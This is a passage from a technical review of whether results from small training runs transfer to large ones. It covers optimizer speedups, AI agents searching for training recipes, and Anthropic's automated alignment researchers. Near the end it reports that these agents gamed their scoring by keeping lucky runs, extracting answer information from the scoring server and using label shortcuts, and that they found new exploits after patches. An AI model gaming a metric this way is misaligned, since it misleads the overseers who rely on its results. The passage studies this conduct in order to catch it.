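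Wen and colleagues, whose comparison of eleven optimizers came up in the first section, found a much smaller benefit. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text. For another six, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted. The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based, like Muon and SOAP:

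| Weights in the model | Speedup of the best matrix-based optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

Curves fitted to the runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Muon was the best optimizer when models were trained on up to four times the usual 20 tokens per weight, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at eight times.

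Liu and colleagues' own results also suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. In their fitted curves, loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.052}$ for Muon and $C^{-0.054}$ for AdamW. If these trends continued, Muon's speedup would shrink by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute. The exponents are so close that rounding alone could change this figure by half.

These speedups also leave out the time Muon takes to orthogonalize. Liu and colleagues say an optimizer takes 1% to 3% as long as the rest of a training step. *Dion* (2025) estimates that for a model with 405 billion weights, the implementation available then would spend about 24 seconds per step on orthogonalization, because many chips repeat the same calculation. This delay comes from splitting matrices among many chips, so it doesn't show up in contests run on a few. Better software can avoid much of it.

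### Making settings carry over: μP

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poorly chosen settings for the larger models caused the decline. They used μP (maximal update parametrization), the scaling rules that μLO also uses. Under μP, one update should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

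How the learning rate should change with width depends on the optimizer. In a layer of width $d$, each output is a sum over $d$ inputs. AdamW moves every weight by about $\eta$, and these moves tend to line up with the inputs, so the output changes by about $\eta d$. To keep this change constant, the learning rate has to be proportional to $1/d$, so a model four times as wide needs a quarter of the learning rate. Muon orthogonalizes its updates, and a square orthogonalized matrix doesn't change the length of the vectors it multiplies. An update therefore changes the output by about $\eta$ at any width, and the same learning rate works for every model.

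This conflicts with the update scale that Liu and colleagues introduced. Their factor keeps the typical change in each weight constant, so the effect on the output grows with the square root of the width. Qiu and colleagues consider it the wrong rule for transferring a learning rate from narrow models to wide ones.

They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million weights and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. AdamW, the baseline, had well-scaled settings throughout. Muon's speedup depended on the rule:

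| Rule for Muon's settings | Speedup at 1.4 billion weights |
|---|---|
| μP, with weight decay proportional to 1/width | about 1.4 |
| Learning rate and weight decay both proportional to 1/width, as for AdamW | below 1.1 |
| Same settings at every size | vanished quickly as models grew |

With the best rule, the speedup stayed near 1.4x at all sizes, and doubling or halving the larger models' settings didn't improve their performance.

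Bad settings can easily hide a speedup because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1% in loss. Wen and colleagues extrapolated Muon's settings for 1.2 billion weights without checking them, so the settings may have been slightly off. Extrapolation can't explain the earlier drop from 1.4 to 1.3, because they tuned Muon directly at those sizes. They also measured the speedup of 1.1 on longer training runs than Qiu and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully comparable.

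μP has limits of its own. Its theory describes extremely wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps, while larger models usually train for longer. It also doesn't supply the 1/width rule for weight decay, which comes from experiments. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the best learning rate still drifted with width for several optimizers, and they advise further checks when widths differ by more than a factor of ten. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate also varied with width, but that a rate borrowed from a smaller model was still nearly optimal because the loss changes little around the optimum.

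### Batch size and larger models

In 2026, NVIDIA researchers tested Muon on much larger models. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on 1 trillion. Both models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both. The benchmark scores were more mixed:

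| Average score | AdamW, 30 billion | Muon, 30 billion | AdamW, 72 billion | Muon, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

On the larger model, Muon used batches twice as large, so it took far fewer steps. Khona and colleagues matched the two optimizers' update sizes instead of tuning each optimizer separately, and they didn't convert the difference in loss into a speedup.

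These results don't fit the prediction that Muon falls behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. NVIDIA's standard batch was 25 million tokens, and Qiu and colleagues used 0.12 million. AdamW did worse as batches grew, while Muon stayed stable. Wen and colleagues also blame batch size for their disagreement with *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, in which Muon did worse at batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer. An optimizer intended for large runs with large batches can therefore look worse than it is in small runs with small ones.

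PyTorch now includes Muon, with Moonshot's update scale as an option. But Muon's advantage in pretraining may not extend to *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a publicly available model, the model trained with Muon scored slightly below the one trained with AdamW on three tests and four points below it on a test of school mathematics. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that which optimizer is better for fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data. Tests on briefly pretrained models could therefore favour the wrong optimizer for models pretrained on more data.

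### Provoking large-scale problems in small models

Khona and colleagues also found an instability in SOAP that makes training diverge only in large models. SOAP rotates each gradient into a new set of axes before applying an Adam-like update. To save time, the standard version recalculates the axes only every ten steps or so and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, the axes were out of date early in training, when gradients change quickly. In a model with 621 million weights, the gradients and the loss oscillated for a while and then settled down, but in a model with 8 billion weights, training diverged. Recalculating the axes at every step, with the newest gradient included, fixed the problem.

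The spikes during the small model's training were the useful sign of this, much as the attention scores were for Kimi K2. A team that looked only at the small model's final loss would have missed it.

Researchers can also produce such signals deliberately in small runs. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that some instabilities known from large models, including the growth of attention scores, also appear in small ones at high learning rates. Larger steps let the query and key weights grow faster, so a small model can develop a problem that would otherwise appear only at a larger size. Remedies that worked on large models also worked on these small ones, so a team can test a fix with little compute.

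The corresponding test for Muon would be to train a small model at several learning rates, with and without QK-Clip, and record the largest attention score in each run. If the scores rise sharply above a certain learning rate, and that rate falls as models grow, the team can estimate when a full-sized model will show the same rise at its normal rate. But a higher learning rate won't reproduce problems with other causes, such as the overhead of splitting matrices among thousands of chips.

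## Training changes found by AI agents on short runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an AI agent run the outer loop of a training contest. The contest uses *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small code base for training language models. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs and try to train a model that matches the largest version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Models are compared on CORE, an average score over 22 tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

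Karpathy's program, autoresearch, has the agent repeat a simple loop:

1. Edit the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop.
2. Train for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure the validation loss in *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of new text.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and undo it otherwise.

Karpathy wrote in his announcement, which Garry's List reposted, that the agent can change the architecture, the optimizer and all the hyperparameters. The agent can't edit the code that prepares the data or computes the score.

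### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy left the agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. According to VentureBeat's report on his posts, the changes together cut the time needed to train a larger model to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Schmid (2026), in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, reports that the larger model has 24 layers and lists the main changes. Some changes fixed oversights: the attention layers lacked a multiplier to sharpen their scores, so each token spread its attention too widely, and one set of embeddings had no regularization. The agent also widened the span of text that some attention layers can see, and adjusted AdamW's $\beta$s, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a GPT-2 speed contest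 like the one that produced Muon, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of that gain came from new architecture code, but people had already tried those ideas in the contest.

The step in scale from the short runs to the target is small. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of nanochat models as 286 million weights with 12 layers and 1.3 billion with 24, a factor of 4.5. Karpathy's notes give about five minutes on eight GPUs for a 12-layer run, and the target takes roughly 24 times as long. Fortune (2026) described the larger model as "still fairly small". Celo2, by comparison, went from its training tasks to a model 540,000 times as large. A modest step can still matter, since Muon's lead over AdamW shrank over a similar range in Wen and colleagues' tests.

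Human choices also help changes carry over. Nanochat calculates the width, learning rates, weight decay and length of training from the number of layers, and Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every depth. The agent therefore tuned a recipe that already adapts to model size, much as μP adapts Muon's settings.

### Luck and the five-minute limit

VentureBeat reports that a researcher asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Luck between runs is probably a minor problem here, because the agent keeps a change only if it beats the best loss so far, so lucky results don't accumulate. Testing 700 useless changes would lower the best loss by about three standard deviations of the noise, according to the best-of-$N$ arithmetic in the first section. That standard deviation was 0.0002 bits per byte in Meng and colleagues' runs with eight-layer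 models and randomly chosen text, so the total reduction would be about 0.0006. By comparison, one of Karpathy's overnight sessions lowered the loss by 0.028 in 126 trials.

Luck can still account for individual changes. Karpathy noted that a short warm-up from an earlier session failed to reproduce, and that a particular random seed didn't help either. The 11% figure covers all 20 changes together, so a few could be useless. CORE scores are also noisy. The 2.02-hour run beat GPT-2's score by 0.0006, while the scores of Meng and colleagues' 24-layer models, again with random text, varied by about 0.006 from run to run.

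The five-minute limit is a more serious concern because it favours changes that speed up early learning. In an early session, the agent halved the batch size, which allows about twice as many updates in five minutes. On nanochat's larger model, people had instead saved time by raising the batch size to a million tokens. The successful test at 24 layers shows that most of the agent's gains were not specific to short runs, or at least that the useful changes outweighed the rest.

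### Tuning 14 numbers instead

Many of the agent's changes were to hyperparameters, which older programs can also tune. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms*, using a model with about 50 million weights. They extracted 14 settings from the training file, including the depth, the batch size and four learning rates, and chose a range for each. Each method had 24 hours of five-minute runs, repeated three times.

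Two of the classical methods did particularly well. TPE builds a statistical model of which settings the good trials have in common. CMA-ES draws settings from a cloud around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the cloud after each batch of results. The language models were Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time:

| Method | What it could change | Best loss, bits per byte |
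|---|---|---|
| Starting point | nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen | the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Opus | the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES and Opus together | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fall short of the best classical methods. This is clear for Qwen, but Opus and TPE are tied, since they differ by only 0.0002 while repeats of each varied by 0.002 to 0.003, although the comparison leaves out the time the language models spent writing their answers.

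Tuning 14 numbers gained as much as freely editing the code. When the Qwen agent was limited to the same 14 settings, it stayed close to the starting values and did worse than random search. The best method used CMA-ES to run the search but had the language model choose the settings in 30% of trials, after seeing CMA-ES's current guess and the spread of settings it was sampling around that guess. All these scores come from five-minute runs, so the methods might rank differently if Ferreira and colleagues trained a larger model with the winning settings.

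Editing code should help an agent most when it has a new idea. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) ran agents on nanochat's 12-layer model and two other small contests, and found that the agents combined known techniques. Prime Intellect, an AI company, required every idea in one of its agent searches to pass a novelty check, but the agents failed to come up with genuinely new optimizer ideas. Relying on known techniques may help transfer, since they have often already worked on larger models. Goldie and colleagues saw something similar when language models proposed learning rules close to PPO.

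### Data recipes at five sizes

Nanochat's largest recent cut in training time, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came when people switched to ClimbMix, a better collection of text. Autoresearch can't make this kind of change because its data are fixed. Meng and colleagues had agents search for ways to select 2.6% of ClimbMix's 553 million documents. Each candidate method is a program that picks documents by features such as length, variety of wording and how well a small language model predicts them.

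To score a candidate, they trained an eight-layer model on a sample of its selection four times, with different seeds, for about ten minutes each. They ran separate searches for the lowest validation loss and the highest CORE score, and generated 1,200 candidates in all. They then trained larger models with the winner of each search, without retuning. The table shows how the loss compares with that from randomly selected documents, so negative numbers are better:

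| Layers | Weights | Winner on loss | Winner on CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 million | −0.0009 | +0.0045 |
| 12 | 286 million | −0.0004 | −0.0003 |
| 16 | 537 million | −0.0004 | −0.0015 |
| 20 | 897 million | +0.0003 | −0.0012 |
| 24 | 1.3 billion | +0.0010 | +0.0009 |

The first recipe's advantage shrank as models grew and was gone at 20 layers. At 24 layers it was slightly behind, but within the variation between runs. The second recipe did poorly on the eight-layer proxy, so a search that used only proxy loss would have rejected it, but it had the lowest loss of all methods at 16 and 20 layers.

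Validation loss may be too harsh a test for data selection. The validation documents come from ClimbMix itself, so a random selection matches their mix of topics and styles, while any other recipe changes that mix. CORE avoids this problem. At 24 layers the second recipe scored 0.273 on CORE, the first 0.265 and random selection 0.261. But the second recipe's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.013, about as large as its lead over random selection, so the evidence for an advantage at that size is weak.

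Results transferred better in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which searched for fine-tuning data recipes with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 21 pairs of recipes, 17 ranked in the same order on both models ($\tau = 0.62$). The best recipe on the small model came second on the large one, 0.02 points behind the winner. These seven recipes were easier to rank than finalists usually are because their scores differed far more, ranging from 26 to 42 on the small model.

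### Hidden datasets in DiscoGen

The target can also be different data instead of a larger model. The benchmark by Goldie and colleagues, described in the first section, tests this by hiding the final datasets from the agent. Its DiscoGen component generates tasks, and DiscoBench is a fixed selection of them for comparing agents.

In one example, an agent has to write the loss function and the network for a reinforcement learning method. It can run experiments on Ant, a simulated robot, and the Atari game Freeway. DiscoGen then uses the agent's code to train new policies on Pusher, another simulated robot, and Craftax, a survival game. DiscoGen creates the code for these hidden tests only after the agent finishes, so the agent can't find it before then. It also restores any files the agent was not supposed to change.

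DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks by combining fields, datasets and editable parts. Each dataset can be used for discovery, for testing or not at all, so four datasets give $3^4 = 81$ arrangements, of which 50 include at least one dataset for discovery and one for testing. About 98% of the tasks come from a single field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets. The number of tasks therefore overstates their variety, and Goldie and colleagues pick a field at random before picking a task.

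The signs of meta-overfitting are mixed. As the first section reported, the best language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell further behind standard human-written code when Goldie and colleagues moved from the discovery datasets to the hidden ones. Devstral2's gap also grew, from 181 Elo points to 216, but GPT-OSS 120B's shrank from 237 to 213. Each rating is uncertain by about 20 points. All three models produced working code in only 52% to 66% of attempts.

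### Tuning the agent itself

In the experiment with 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks described in the section on reinforcement learning, Goldie and colleagues searched over prompts for the research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the prompt to raise scores on the hidden datasets, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did the research. After each round, Sonnet received the scores on both the discovery and hidden datasets.

The hidden scores rose with the number of tasks, but the discovery scores show no such trend:

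| Tasks used to tune the prompt | Discovery score, familiar fields | Discovery score, new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 979 |
| 5 | 1063 | 985 |
| 10 | 935 | 1031 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1005 |

A team that looked only at discovery scores in familiar fields would choose the prompt tuned on five tasks. On hidden datasets, that prompt is 89 points behind the prompt tuned on 30 tasks, so its algorithms would lose about 63% of comparisons with the other prompt's algorithms. In new fields, the prompt tuned on ten tasks has the best discovery scores, but the difference on hidden datasets is within the uncertainty.

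Variety may help by making the prompts more general. Prompts tuned on few tasks focus on the details of those tasks, while those tuned on many give broader advice about machine learning and discovery. The ratings compare the four prompts only with one another, so they don't measure how good the best prompt is in absolute terms.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained the language model's weights on automatically generated research tasks instead of tuning its prompt. The trained agents also did better on a separate benchmark and on the autoresearch task, where they improved the loss by 5% on the first attempt. The best method in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison gained less than 2% in 24 hours, so the 5% gain is probably due to a weaker starting point. The experiment shows that this kind of training can improve performance on new tasks, but not how much of the improvement comes from the variety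 of the training tasks.

### Four hours on a proxy, then a clean run

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten existing research projects, each with its own training algorithm. The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and can check a proxy score that takes little compute as often as it likes. The benchmark then keeps only the agent's code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scores the resulting model with an evaluator the agent has never seen. The original algorithm goes through the same procedure, so it is a fair baseline, though not always a well-tuned one.

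Chi and colleagues tested six AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. On their scale, a useless model scores 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1. The attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them ended below the original algorithm's score.

Of those 124 attempts, 19 produced no model to score. Eight agents left no usable code, and the code from another 11 ran but didn't save a valid model. These were engineering failures, so they aren't evidence for or against transfer. The other 105 attempts each produced a working model that was worse than the original.

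At most 105 of these changes failed to transfer. The true number may be lower because the table of results gives only final scores, and some of the changes may never have helped on the proxy. About 70 of the 105 fell just short, scoring at least 0.095, so random variation between runs could explain some of the shortfall. Meta-overfitting is less likely than in Lion's search because the agents tried so few candidates. The median GPT-5.6 configuration ran four evaluations at the lowest effort and 16 at the highest.

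The relation between proxy and final test varied by task. Four of the ten show the range:

| Task | Proxy | Final test | Working attempts that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging 72 image models | 2,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures, including those 2,000 | 28 of 28 |
| Removing 70% of a language model's weights | validation text | test text from the same source | 27 of 28 |
| Training a model to judge answers | 512 pairs of answers | 2,985 pairs, including those 512 | 8 of 29 |
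| Training a small model to imitate a larger one | school and contest mathematics | harder contest mathematics | 5 of 25 |

Two of these proxies, for the image models and the judging task, share data with the final test. For the image models, the agent had access to a fifth of the final pictures and could fit its choices to them. This probably explains only part of the gains. One agent measured an improvement of 1.45 percentage points on the visible pictures. If it had gained nothing on the rest, its final improvement would have been about 0.3 points, but every working attempt gained at least 0.6. Most attempts at the judging task failed despite the shared data.

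The first two tasks also had weak baselines. The original method for the image models averages all 72, and the original method for removing weights does no retraining. The high success rates on these tasks may reflect the room left for improvement more than the quality of the proxy. The imitation task had the lowest success rate of the four and the only proxy from an entirely different benchmark. This is consistent with distant proxies being poor guides, but one task isn't enough to establish that.

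### Run settings and learning rules

Chi and colleagues also used a separate language model to classify what the agents changed in their submitted code. The analysis excluded submissions from one AI model, Kimi K3, and 17 submissions without a classifiable change. Of the 263 remaining submissions, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss function, update rule, training data or source of feedback.

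Submissions that changed how the model learns scored an average of 0.226, and the others averaged 0.126. Much of this gap comes from one task, in which a language model learns to play Sokoban. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger AI models also attempted such changes more often, so the gap partly reflects the strength of the AI model that made each submission. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning process rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

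The Sokoban result also shows a limit of the benchmark. The original algorithm used reinforcement learning. The agents that reached a perfect score generated many puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. This works well only because a program can solve Sokoban puzzles. AI4AI-Bench trains the same starting model for the same purpose in the final run, so readers can't tell from its scores whether an agent found a better general training method or a good solution to one task. DiscoGen's hidden datasets make it possible to tell the difference, but so far only with weaker AI models and tasks that need less compute.

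## Automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

The agents in the previous section tried to lower a model's loss or raise its accuracy. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also used agents for *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 announcement from Anthropic, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a model well from unreliable labels. Their best method closed 97% of the gap to training on correct labels, while two researchers tuning earlier methods had closed 23%. It also worked on mathematics and, less well, on code. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, it made no measurable difference.

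### Learning from a weaker teacher

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This works as long as people can tell. If a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, people will sometimes reward the wrong answer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this at OpenAI with existing models. A small model takes the place of the people, though its mistakes may not resemble theirs, and a larger model takes the place of the system they supervise:

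1. Train the small model, the *teacher*, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, the *student*, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

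Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 64.6%. The student has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A PGR of 0.97 would require an accuracy of 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. PGR also becomes noisier as the gap between teacher and ceiling narrows. A one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were 65%.

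A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. But it can learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tests when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. An extra loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, simple training on the teacher's labels usually recovered only about 10%. None of the methods worked in every setting.

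### Nine agents and two small models

Anthropic's agents worked on this harder task of predicting preferences. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Jiaxin Wen (not the Wen of the optimizer comparisons), Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

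Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Each agent then received these baselines, its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They could not see the correct labels, but could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

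Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They also only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Their result of 0.23 is therefore a reasonable baseline for existing methods, but it doesn't show what people could have found in 800 hours.

Giving the agents different starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and made slower progress. They still reached almost three times the human score. Running separate searches also helped in the Lion project.

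Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategies | Find a direction in the student's internal activity that seems to separate right from wrong, then reward consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimate when the teacher is wrong and correct its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keep the half of the labels that best fit how the student represents the examples | 0.75 |
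| MDL Curriculum | Train on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Soften the labels from which the student learns least | 0.62 |

MDL Curriculum is simple. The student trains for two epochs on the more confident half of the labels, then for three on the full set at half the learning rate. It still scored almost three times as high as the best human-tuned baseline. Early in the search, more complicated methods did better, but later PGR continued to rise while complexity stayed about the same.

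### Correcting the teacher's labels

EM Posterior deserves a closer look because it is the method that Wen and colleagues say they tried in production. Each example is a request with two answers, A and B, and the teacher's label is the answer it prefers. The method works as follows:

1. Before any training, ask the student which answer is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the answers. For each prompt, record the *margin*, the log-probability of A minus that of B. Three wordings and two orders give six margins.
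2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether teacher and student agree.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's average margin by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that A is better.
4. Sharpen the confident probabilities, soften the uncertain ones, and train the student on the result.
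5. Repeat with the trained student's predictions in place of the original margins. The method does this for two rounds.

The second step uses no correct labels. The method chooses the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable given the student's predictions, so it needs a student whose predictions contain some information before training.

The third step can be written in simplified form. Let $m$ be the average margin, $t$ the probability that the teacher picks A when A is better, and $f$ the probability that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher picked A, then

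$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = m + \log\frac{t}{f}.$$

If a teacher has $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$, the last term is 0.85. When the student favours B with a margin of −1.1, the sum is −0.25 and the probability of A is 44%, so the label narrowly changes from the teacher's A to B. With a margin of −0.1, the probability of A is 68% and the label remains A. The student can change a label only when its margin against the teacher exceeds 0.85, so a student with weak margins trains on nearly the same labels as before.

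### A test set used as a validation set

The agents never trained on the test examples, but they could request as many scores on them as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "a validation set with an OOD split". OOD, or out of distribution, means that the data came from different sources than the training data. The 0.97 is therefore a score on the proxy task. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tests.

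Luck can't explain most of the rise. Suppose the test set had 2,000 examples and the gap were 20 points, as in the example above. Each accuracy score would then have a sampling error of about one point. By the best-of-$N$ arithmetic in the first section, trying 1,000 equally good variants would raise the best score by at most about 3.2 points, or 0.16 in PGR, compared with the 0.74 the agents gained. But luck could easily account for the difference between the methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97.

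Experiments with other agents also suggest that ordinary search overfits little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight datasets, including one of chatbot preferences. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent largely matched the original result without seeing a validation score, and so short a description can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set. Searching agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether they had beaten their previous best.

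But when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. These gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

Anthropic's agents were somewhere between these two cases. They could see only scores, but some gamed the scoring. They kept lucky runs and built on them, used the scoring server to get information about the right answers, or found ways to predict labels without the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. *Automated alignment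 is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as an early stage of automation, in which people still have to judge whether agents have improved alignment or only the metric.

Subtler overfitting may still have affected which method won. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier tests on machine-learning competitions in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, since test scores are noisy too. The check that Bertran and colleagues used would suit the 0.97 method well. An agent with no access to the server would receive a one-sentence description of the method, and its result would be scored once on new preference data.

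### New tasks for the same two models

Wen and colleagues did test two of the methods on tasks that had played no part in the search. In one, the student judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and in the other whether a program is correct. The researchers could retune the hyperparameters but not change the methods themselves:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
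| Agents' second method | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

The best method's 0.47 on code was still double the human-tuned baseline, so its advantage transferred to both tasks. These scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents couldn't tune the method to them during the search. But the teacher and student were the same two Qwen models as before, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage transfers to other models.

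The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Such a method would score very well in any search where those initial predictions are accurate. Its PGR on chat preferences would not reveal this dependence, but a researcher could have found it by measuring the untrained student's accuracy on each task.

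### Shortcuts that survive a change of questions

The researchers had reserved mathematics and code for testing because agents that searched on those tasks found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could label solutions by counting answers, without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge of mathematics.

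Each task also had an out-of-distribution test, which should in principle catch methods that work only on familiar data, but methods that exploited shortcuts also scored well on these tests. For mathematics, the training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K and the test problems from AIME, an American competition. For code, the test problems were harder ones from the same collection as the training problems.

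This is probably because the tests changed the questions but not how the researchers produced the answers. If four of ten attempts at a problem give the correct answer, 12, and the other six give 7, 9, 10, 15, 18 and 20, choosing the most common answer still gives 12, even though most attempts are wrong. This works because correct solutions agree and mistakes tend to differ, and it also works on competition problems unless the attempts begin to share the same mistake. On the code task, agents grouped the programs by the language model that wrote them, since some models were right more often than others. A harder problem can lower every model's success rate without changing their ranking.

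A split exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. For mathematics, such a split would use attempts chosen so that the most common answer is often wrong. For code, it would use programs from different models, or equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs from each model. The researchers had balanced the labels at every level of difficulty, which ruled out guessing the label from difficulty but not from which model wrote the program.

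The chat test was stronger in this respect. Its out-of-distribution pairs came from two separate benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so both the requests and the answers had a different origin. A shortcut would have to work across several independently built datasets. Wen and colleagues chose chat for the search partly because it was harder to game, and they recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search on three to five benchmarks at once and found that searching on only one didn't generalize.

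### What went to production

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method was tried on the production model. Wen and colleagues call it "one of AARs' top-performing ideas" and identify it as EM Posterior, with a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's announcement says the researchers tried the agents' most effective method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* follows the announcement, reporting that the "winning method" had no significant effect on the production model. Wen and colleagues' technical post is probably right, since it names the method and points to its pseudocode.

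The announcement reads as if one method scored 0.97 on chat, worked on two new tasks and then failed in production. According to the technical post, the method that failed had recovered a fifth less of the gap than the best one, and there is no report of anyone trying the best one on Sonnet 4. The production test therefore can't show that success on new datasets is a poor predictor of success on a larger model.

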